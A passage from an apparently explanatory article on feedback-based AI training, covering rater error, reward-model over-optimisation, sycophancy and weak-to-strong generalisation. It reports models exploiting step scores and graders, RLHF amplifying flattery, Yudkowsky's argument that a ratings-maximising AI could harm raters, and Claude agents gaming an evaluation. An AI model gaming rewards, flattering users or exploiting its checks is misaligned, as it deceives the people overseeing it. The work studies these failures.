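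The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, using their large reward model in place of the labellers. Step-by-step feedback again gave better results, at every amount of data. They explain that most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong gives little information, while marking the first wrong step shows where the solution failed and that the earlier steps were correct.

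These labels may not have limited the model much, because a labeller can confirm a line of algebra without having thought of it. Labellers could also mark a step as neutral if it was valid but seemed a poor idea. The best of the four methods tested for scoring solutions counted neutral steps as good, so the reward model scored steps more on whether they were correct than on whether they looked promising. A Go expert has no similar way to confirm that an odd move is sound. Step-by-step feedback should be safest where raters can check a step without knowing where it leads.

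The experiment didn't test the other half of the trade-off, because the researchers never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They measured only how well the reward model picked from a fixed set of solutions. An agent trained to get high scores from the reward model might have found ways to exploit it.

### What models trained only on answers have shown

By 2025 the leading example was R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on maths, coding and logic problems using feedback on results. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its working and answer in the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model saw no worked examples in this training, because the researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could find. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, its accuracy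 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor.

The starting success rate of 15.6% helps explain why sparse feedback was enough. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each training question. If the model succeeds at that rate on a question, at least one of the 16 answers will be correct 93% of the time.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. Rewarding this preference about how the model should reason made the reasoning easier to read, but the model got slightly fewer answers right.

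DeepSeek also tried step-by-step reward models early in the project and abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the step scores. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a reward model can be good at picking from solutions that weren't optimized to score well on it and still fail once a model trains against it for thousands of steps. DeepSeek was also worried about exploitation of reward models trained on preferences, and used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning.

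Step scores can now come from results instead of people. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a program has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A strange but effective step gets a high score because no rater's opinion affects the calculation. The method needs some of the continuations to succeed, which is why it gave Prakash and Buvanesh no useful signal.

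R1-Zero was trained against ground truth, not human preferences, and the people it outscored were competitors who had no part in its training. It shows that a model can find better methods when the feedback doesn't prescribe any, provided that the model sometimes succeeds and the check is hard to game. Preference training meets that last condition less well, because human raters are much easier to fool.

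### Getting more from each judgement

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information. A rater who also explains the choice in writing can identify which paragraph failed and why, which is useful even when every attempt fails.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert time this could save on fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A larger Claude model stood in for the expert, commenting on the outputs and scoring them. A weaker model learned to grade from that feedback, and its grades served as the reward. The researchers periodically collected feedback on the latest outputs and updated the grader, so that the model being trained had less time to exploit the grader's mistakes.

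They compared the results with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. Each percentage is the share of that training's improvement that a method achieved.

| How the grader used the feedback | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| As guidance in its instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
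| As training data | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For the experiment plans, a grader with the expert feedback in its instructions did no better than one without it. Training the grader on the feedback worked for both tasks.

The comments seem to have mattered more than the scores. In the story task, a grader trained only on the comments did as well as one that also saw the expert's scores. A grader trained only on the scores was much easier to exploit, even with several times as much data. After every update, the stories began getting worse within 200 training steps.

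The study covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and its expert is a language model, which is probably more consistent than a person. It also measured success by the expert's scores, so the results show how efficiently a model can learn what an expert likes, but not whether it surpassed the expert's judgement. Written advice may even make that harder, because an expert who explains how a story should go is prescribing a method, as the Go expert does by scoring every move.

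### Long tasks with a single verdict at the end

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, because small risks of failure add up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, it completes 10 steps 60% of the time, 50 steps 8% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the time. At 100 steps, about 1.2% of pairs of attempts would contain one success and one failure. A rater who could mark the first mistake could give useful feedback on almost every attempt, because that mistake would come at varying points, around step 20 on average.

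Answer length alone doesn't prevent learning. R1-Zero's answers could run to 65,536 tokens, and each got one score at the end, which GRPO applies equally to every token. But DeepSeek was able to train on about 5.3 million answers (512 per step for 10,400 steps). A person who spent one minute grading each would need nearly 89,000 hours.

Real projects allow far fewer attempts than maths problems do. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, which is easy to arrange for a maths problem but would be a lot of marketing campaigns or drug trials. The automatic method of scoring steps also isn't available for real projects outside a simulator, because it would require, for example, returning to the third week of a campaign and rerunning it from there fifty times.

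Milestones are the most practical alternative, and potentials give a safe way to reward them. In an example Klassen takes from the 1999 paper, an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subgoals. The potential is minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining. If the whole route takes about 100 steps, the potential is −50 after two subgoals and −30 after three, so the agent gets a bonus of 20 for the third. It can't gain by losing a flag and collecting it again, because losing the flag would take away the same 20 points. For a software project, the subgoals might be a working prototype, a passed security review and a first paying customer, as long as the final result still counts and raters can confirm each milestone without relying on the agent's word.

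It is still unknown how well this works when people judge projects that last for weeks. The successes so far come from tasks that a program can check in seconds, or from texts of about 1,000 words.

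## Check whether raters' errors are random or shared

An agent can become more accurate than any of its raters if they make different mistakes. Training on many people's choices works rather like taking a vote. Mistakes that differ from rater to rater cancel out, but the agent learns the mistakes that most raters make.

### How a vote removes random errors

Suppose three raters judge the same pair, each picks the better output 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 35.2%, and the majority does worse than any one of them. For an odd number of raters *n*, each right with probability *p*,

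$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 that adding jurors makes a jury's majority more reliable if each juror's probability of being right, *p*, is above one half, and less reliable if *p* is below one half. The same applies to raters.

All this assumes independent errors. Suppose instead that the raters share a misconception. It affects a quarter of the pairs, and on those each rater is right only 10% of the time. On the rest, each is right 90% of the time. A single rater is still right on 70% of pairs overall, but a vote now helps much less:

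| Number of raters | Each right 70% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 70% of the time, with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% | 75% |

When raters share the misconception, adding more raters removes only their occasional slips, so accuracy can't rise above 75%, the share of pairs on which most raters are right.

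Developers often pay only one person to judge each pair of outputs, so raters don't vote on each pair. The reward model pools their judgments by fitting a single scale of scores to everyone's choices. If raters pick the better kind of output 70% of the time, it gets the higher score, and the agent has a reason to produce it every time. If they pick it only 40% of the time, the scores are reversed and the agent has a reason never to produce it. This fits the Atari results, in which the contractors' occasional mistakes did little harm in most games but their shared preference for hitting the ball carried over to the agent.

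### A chess model that outplayed its examples

The best-known demonstration of this effect uses imitation. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The models received no board positions, rules or player ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths, to get its own rating.

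The results depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses among moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely. At 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different blunders. A model that imitates these players perfectly blunders 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0, it always plays the best move, because only 10% of players choose any one blunder. Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature acts as a majority vote. They also proved that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best person it imitates if everyone contributes equally to every position, because its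 expected score is the average of theirs. Most of the improvement in chess came from a small number of positions where the vote avoided a serious blunder.

The model with the 1500 cap didn't surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who blunders at random. They don't think a 1500 player is like a 2000 player who blunders at random, because players rated 1500 mostly share the same gaps in knowledge. In positions that came up often, moves varied less in the games with the higher cap, which fits this explanation. But none of the three models got much beyond 1500, so the limit may also have come from the small network.

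In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on paragraphs by 100 simulated experts, each right about only 20% of a set of invented facts. The experts' wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer was usually the most common one, and the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the most common answer isn't reliable. A model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. In experiments testing this, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet the model could become highly accurate.

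Neither study used preference training, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly excluded it. Random errors also cancel in comparisons, but raters have to be more accurate. The best chess move only needs more votes than any other move, so 20% of the votes can be enough. In a comparison, every mistaken vote goes to the other output, so more than half of the raters must be right about that kind of pair. People have the advantage of writing about what they know, and letting raters skip pairs they don't understand could give comparisons a similar advantage.

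Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find. Finding such solutions requires something more, such as the trial-and-error search in preference training.

### Yudkowsky's argument and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable" rather than random. A network learns a regular pattern whether or not it is a mistake, so a reward model that includes the raters' errors predicts their choices better than one that captures only what they want. An agent that maximises such a model will favour the cases in which raters approve of something bad. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

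Image classifiers can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, but only while the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. In tests where one particular wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. These results are therefore good evidence that random errors usually do limited harm, but they provide little evidence about cases in which most raters are wrong.

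Real training doesn't perfectly maximise the reward model's score. Developers start from a pretrained model, penalise drift from it and stop training early. Stiennon and colleagues varied this penalty when training models to write summaries. As they weakened it, the reward model's score kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp". They were useless but hardly dangerous, and any reader could see that something had gone wrong.

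Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument answer that the errors to worry about are the ones nobody notices. Bribing or threatening raters would be a large departure from a pretrained model's usual behaviour and probably wouldn't work. A confident tone does sway raters, and adopting one is a much smaller departure. A model trained on a great deal of text about people may also be better at predicting what fools them.

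Yudkowsky's premise seems right, and it implies that raters' choices alone can't make an agent's judgement better than theirs where most of them are wrong, though pretraining sometimes corrects the error. His conclusion requires much more, including an agent powerful enough to find the most harmful errors and developers who let it keep optimising. How hard developers optimise against the reward model partly determines whether the result is a slightly worse assistant or something disastrous.

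### How far an agent can safely push a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of reward over-optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a small model and checked the results with the gold one.

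They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far each method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

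$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation undoes the gain. Each method has its own values. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At a *d* of 5, the true score has lost all its gain, although the small reward model's score may still be rising.

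Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could be optimised further against them before its true score fell, and that score reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started with a higher score, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

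Random noise alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then half of any gain in the score is a gain in true quality. The agent improves more slowly than its score, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the comparisons, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds.

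The gold model defined success in this experiment, so its labels contained no errors. The true score still fell because the small reward models were imperfect copies of the gold model. Human raters introduce another gap, between their judgments and what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main thing their experiment leaves out. Collecting more comparisons brings the reward model closer to the raters' judgments, but it doesn't correct mistakes the raters share.

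Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere and made it more precise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to models trained directly on preferences, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

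$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is that comparisons help an agent pick the best of the outputs they cover, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If the gain were exactly proportional to this expression and *K* were large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Allowing more drift than log *M* supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

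Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The square root of log *M* fitted the peak gains very well, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. The trend also held when they randomised the labels, changing 33.6% of them. These errors were independent and more likely when a pair was close in quality, so averaging can remove them. The experiment did not include shared errors, and the researchers list human preferences as still to be tested.

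### Length and flattery

The best-studied shared biases are preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. Longer answers are often better because they can contain more information, but raters and reward models are biased when they favour words that add nothing. Gao and colleagues report that, in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

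Researchers call the preference for agreement sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. It also shows how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is then about 0.2. Under the usual training objective, which weighs the reward against a penalty for drift, the best possible agent satisfies

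$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,\text{gap}/\text{penalty weight}}$$

if all agreeing answers score the same and all correcting answers score the same. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.05. The raters were nearly indifferent, but the agent is not.

The direction depends on the strength of preferences as well as their number, because the reward model averages log-odds. If raters favour agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but favour correction 95% of the time on the tenth, the average favours correction. A developer who counts only which side wins more pairs would predict the wrong direction.

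Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of *n* answers, agreement rose with *n* on those questions and fell on the others.

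Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias is worse when the person who asked a question rates the answers, since anyone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it. They haven't tested this, but it would be easy to test by having independent raters rate the same answers.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. When it was trained without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change from before training. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same in both cases, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

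Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The trained agent produces different answers, and the new bias may appear only in those. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule this out. They recommend checking the trained agent's own outputs for correctness, length, confidence and flattery together.

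### How to estimate shared error

High agreement among raters is not good evidence that they are right, because they may share the same errors. In the example with the shared misconception, any two raters agree on 82% of pairs, but they would agree on only 58% if each were right 70% of the time independently. The raters with the shared misconception therefore look more reliable, even though a vote can't remove the errors they share.

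How a company hires and instructs raters can make their errors more alike. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers, which would tend to select people with the same blind spots. Instructions to pick text that meets certain constraints can also lead raters as a group to prefer evasive answers. Extra time doesn't necessarily help. The paper cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

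The most direct check is to have experts relabel a random sample of pairs that several ordinary raters have judged separately. If each rater is wrong 30% of the time and the errors are independent, two raters will both be wrong on 9% of pairs, compared with 21% under the shared misconception. A sample of 300 pairs is enough to tell these apart, since an observed 21% would mean a true rate of roughly 16–26%.

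Some of this overlap may come from hard pairs, on which all raters do a little worse. Voting still helps on those pairs as long as most raters are right. The agent is therefore limited by the share of pairs on which a clear majority of raters contradicts the experts, and a developer should read those pairs to find out what they have in common.

Experts also make mistakes. Hardy's *All that Glitters* examined ratings of classroom teaching and found that the usual measures of label quality can miss errors in expert "gold" labels. At least two experts should therefore judge each pair independently, with more time and information than the raters had, and explain their judgments where they disagree.

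When experts are scarce, a developer can compare groups of raters who are likely to have different blind spots, such as nurses and patients judging medical advice. If the question has a right answer and the two groups' majorities disagree on 20% of pairs, at least one majority is wrong on each of those pairs, so the average error rate of the two majorities is at least 10%. The true rate may be much higher, because this comparison can't detect mistakes that both groups make. Experts should therefore spend some of their time on pairs on which everyone agreed.

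A developer who suspects a particular bias can construct pairs of answers to test for it. To test for flattery, the developer can have raters judge the same two answers under two versions of a question, one where the user suggests the right answer and one where the user suggests the wrong one. To test for a bias towards length, raters can be asked to compare an answer with a copy padded with repetition. Suppose 50 raters see each version of the flattery question, and support for the correct answer falls from 80% to 45% when the user suggests the wrong one. Most raters who see that version then favour the wrong answer, and hiring another 500 similar raters would only make the reward model more likely to score it higher.

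## Check what the pretrained model already knows

Where most raters share a mistake, a pretrained model may already have learned the right answer. Suppose a rater thinks that *actuellement* means "actually", and because of this she picks the worse translation in 5% of pairs. The rule "choose the more correct French" fits the other 95% of her choices, and the rule "choose the more correct French, except with *actuellement*" fits all of them. A language model pretrained on a lot of French already has something like the first rule, but it would have to learn the exception from her labels. After brief training on those labels, it may apply only the first rule and so choose *en fait* where she would choose *actuellement*.

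In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. This can happen even when some labels are wrong, because they mainly help the model identify a concept it already learned in pretraining. With enough training, though, the model may also learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors.

### A small model in place of the rater

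Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model standing in for the human supervisor. They followed three steps for each task:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label examples it had not seen. These labels contained the small model's mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
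3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best result the student could be expected to reach. They called this the ceiling.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. To compare results across tasks, the researchers defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

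$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, gets a PGR of 0.

Those accuracies could arise if, on 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 60 right and the student corrects 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes, copies the other 25, and adds 5 of its own. The student would then agree with the supervisor on 80 questions, 55 that both got right and 25 that both got wrong. Burns and colleagues found that, on every kind of task, students agreed with their supervisors more often than they would have if they had copied none of the mistakes.

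| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when supervisor and student are close in size | PGR falls |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

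The students did worst at predicting preferences, the task that matters most for preference training because it is the job of a reward model. The "correct" labels in that task were human preferences, so even a PGR of 100% would have shown only that a student could predict people's choices as well as a model trained on those choices. It would not have shown that the student could surpass people's judgement. The researchers also never trained an agent against these reward models.

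These figures describe models from 2023. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) summarizes later work and reports that weak supervision still usually recovers only part of the gap, and that plain training can overfit the supervisor's errors.

### Encouraging the student to disagree

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. Instead of training towards the supervisor's label alone, they trained towards a mixture:

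$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{supervisor's label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own answer}$$

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training. At that value, if the supervisor labels a statement false (0) and the student leans towards true (1), the target is 0.75, which pushes the student further towards its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* also describes the result in terms of model generations. GPT-4, supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2, typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

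The method relies on the student being right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. It slightly lowered accuracy for smaller students. Burns and colleagues also set the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as true, which is practical only for questions with a few possible answers in known proportions.

Other additions helped on the other tasks. In chess, the researchers crossed a large gap in model size in several steps, with each model labelling puzzles for the next larger one. For preferences, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without showing it which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, perhaps because it made the relevant concepts easier to use. Also stopping training at the best moment raised it to 30–40%, but they needed the human labels to find that moment,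 so a developer without them would have had to guess.

### Why pretraining matters and the supervisor's bias sets a limit

If the labels work by pointing to existing knowledge, a model with too little pretraining shouldn't benefit from them. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. They trained each checkpoint to predict preferences for helpful or harmless answers, using labels from a supervisor model with about 1 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 from Pythia, failed to surpass the supervisor. Performance improved with later checkpoints and then levelled off.

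The gains correlated closely with how accurately a simple linear classifier could predict the right preference from a copy's internal activity. For Pythia on harmlessness, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in gains and predicted them better than the usual measure of pretraining progress. Part of this correlation comes from the setup, because the students were also linear classifiers on top of frozen models. Developers can still use the classifier as a cheap test before collecting many labels.

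Yao and colleagues also proved a bound for a simplified model with a single concept to learn. Pretraining puts the student near the right concept, and training on weak labels then pulls it closer until its expected squared distance from the truth settles below

$$\text{noise from individual training steps} + 2\left(\frac{\phi}{\mu}\right)^2$$

Here φ limits how much the supervisor's systematic errors can distort training, and μ measures how strongly the task pulls the student back towards the truth. Halving φ cuts the second term to a quarter of its size. Smaller training steps reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. In the researchers' simulations, students that trained for too long drifted back towards the supervisor's level of error.

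Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more detailed account of how labels draw out knowledge. In their model, pretraining has narrowed the search for the right feature to an *s*-dimensional space, and the weak labels show where in that space it lies. The number of examples needed grows roughly as *s*<sup>3/2</sup>, however many dimensions the full input has. If pretraining has narrowed 10,000 dimensions to 100, *s*<sup>3/2</sup> is 1,000. But they guarantee only that the student's error will fall to the weak model's level, not below it. Their result therefore explains how a student can learn efficiently from a weak supervisor and keep its other abilities, but not how it becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

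### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Students copy only the errors they can learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that are linear, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen model. In the basic case,

$$\text{supervisor's error} - \text{student's error} = \text{error the student can't reproduce} - \text{student's error on perfect labels}$$

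Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Numbers like these arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If it can reproduce only 1 of the supervisor's 5 points of error, its total error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can reproduce 4, its total is 2 + 4 = 6, more than the supervisor's 5.

A less accurate rater can therefore train a better model. Suppose one rater makes scattered mistakes on 30% of pairs, and another is wrong on only 20%, but always because she prefers the longer answer. A model can easily learn the second rater's preference for length, while the first rater's mistakes have no pattern for it to learn.

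Developers can't find the better supervisor just by comparing supervisors' labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the unlabelled data and each supervisor's answers are identical. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Developers need correct answers to tell the two situations apart, though a fairly small number may be enough.

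### Training only on labels that seem reliable

Another approach is to keep the supervisor but discard its doubtful labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether the model's answer was correct. They trained this filter on questions with known answers, often from a different test in the same format, and then kept the labels it scored as most likely to be correct. On general-knowledge questions, the weak Qwen model was right about 53% of the time, but 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct.

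The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest student in each set. Every trained student within a row received the same number of examples.

| Task and models | Weak supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths, Qwen | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
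| Chess puzzles, Qwen | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the general-knowledge row, the student was far better than its supervisor before it was trained on any labels. Its PGR was already 78% by the formula of Burns and colleagues. A high PGR can therefore reflect what the student could already do, which is why Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured improvement over the untrained student instead. Anyone reporting a PGR should also give the untrained student's score.

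Filtered weak labels beat correct ones in the Qwen chess test, partly because the answer key accepts only one move and some of the kept moves that it marks wrong were at least as good. But when the researchers replaced the kept labels with the official answers, the largest student still scored 43.6%, well above the 39.9% it reached with official answers to randomly chosen puzzles. So most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter chose. When each student then labelled puzzles for the next larger one, the largest reached 48.2%.

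This method is hard to apply to human raters because a developer can't read their internal activity. The filter also worked less well when the task's format changed, and the researchers didn't test it on preferences.

### Preferences on unfamiliar data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested preferences using six collections of compared answers, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small model learned from the original preference labels in one collection, then labelled more pairs from that collection to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested both models on that collection and on the other two of the same kind.

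The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness. Guessing would score 50%.

| Student and test collection | Supervisor | Plain student | Anchored student | Strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
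| Llama, UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 67.4 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 71.9 |

The plain Qwen student scored three points below its supervisor on the collection it had learned from. Plain students beat their supervisors on familiar data in nine of the 12 combinations of collection and model family. On unfamiliar collections, they did so in 22 of 24 tests, by about 2.4 points on average. Students therefore often surpass a weak supervisor, but by small margins.

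On unfamiliar collections, plain students also scored an average of 6.37 points lower than strong models trained on those collections' own labels. Only 1.15 points of this gap came from using weak labels. The other 5.22 points would have remained if the students had learned from the first collection's original labels. A developer who moves a reward model to a new kind of conversation may therefore gain more from collecting labels there than from finding a better supervisor for the old data.

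The remedy, anchoring, penalises the student when its internal representation of an answer moves away from that of a frozen pretrained copy. This cut the part of the gap due to weak labels to 0.23 points, which suggests that plain training had overwritten useful knowledge. Anchoring didn't help Qwen on Anthropic Helpful. Nobody in this study trained an agent against the improved reward models, so we don't yet know how they hold up under optimisation.

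PGR can be misleading when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. In one test from the same results, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling model 71.31%. A student trained with the confidence method scored 72.77%, which is less than two points above the supervisor but gives a PGR of about 660%.

Training can also damage abilities it doesn't target. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learned maths from a smaller expert model. The student's score on hard science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the expert's 51.8, but its score on following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9. That drop is too small to mean much alone, but a developer who tested only maths would miss a larger one.

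### AI agents that searched for better methods

AI agents have also worked on the problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the supervisor had half a billion. Claude agents then raised the PGR to 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents each started with a vague direction and shared a forum and a server that evaluated their methods.

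That server matters because nobody can calculate a PGR without correct answers, so the agents had ground truth to guide their search. They found a method that worked for one pair of models on one set of chats, and Anthropic reports that they also gamed the evaluation in ways it hadn't anticipated. According to The Decoder's headline, the results vanished in production. The experiment is good evidence that agents can improve a measurable score quickly, but much weaker evidence that they can find methods for tasks where nobody has the answers.

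### Is a weak model like a person?

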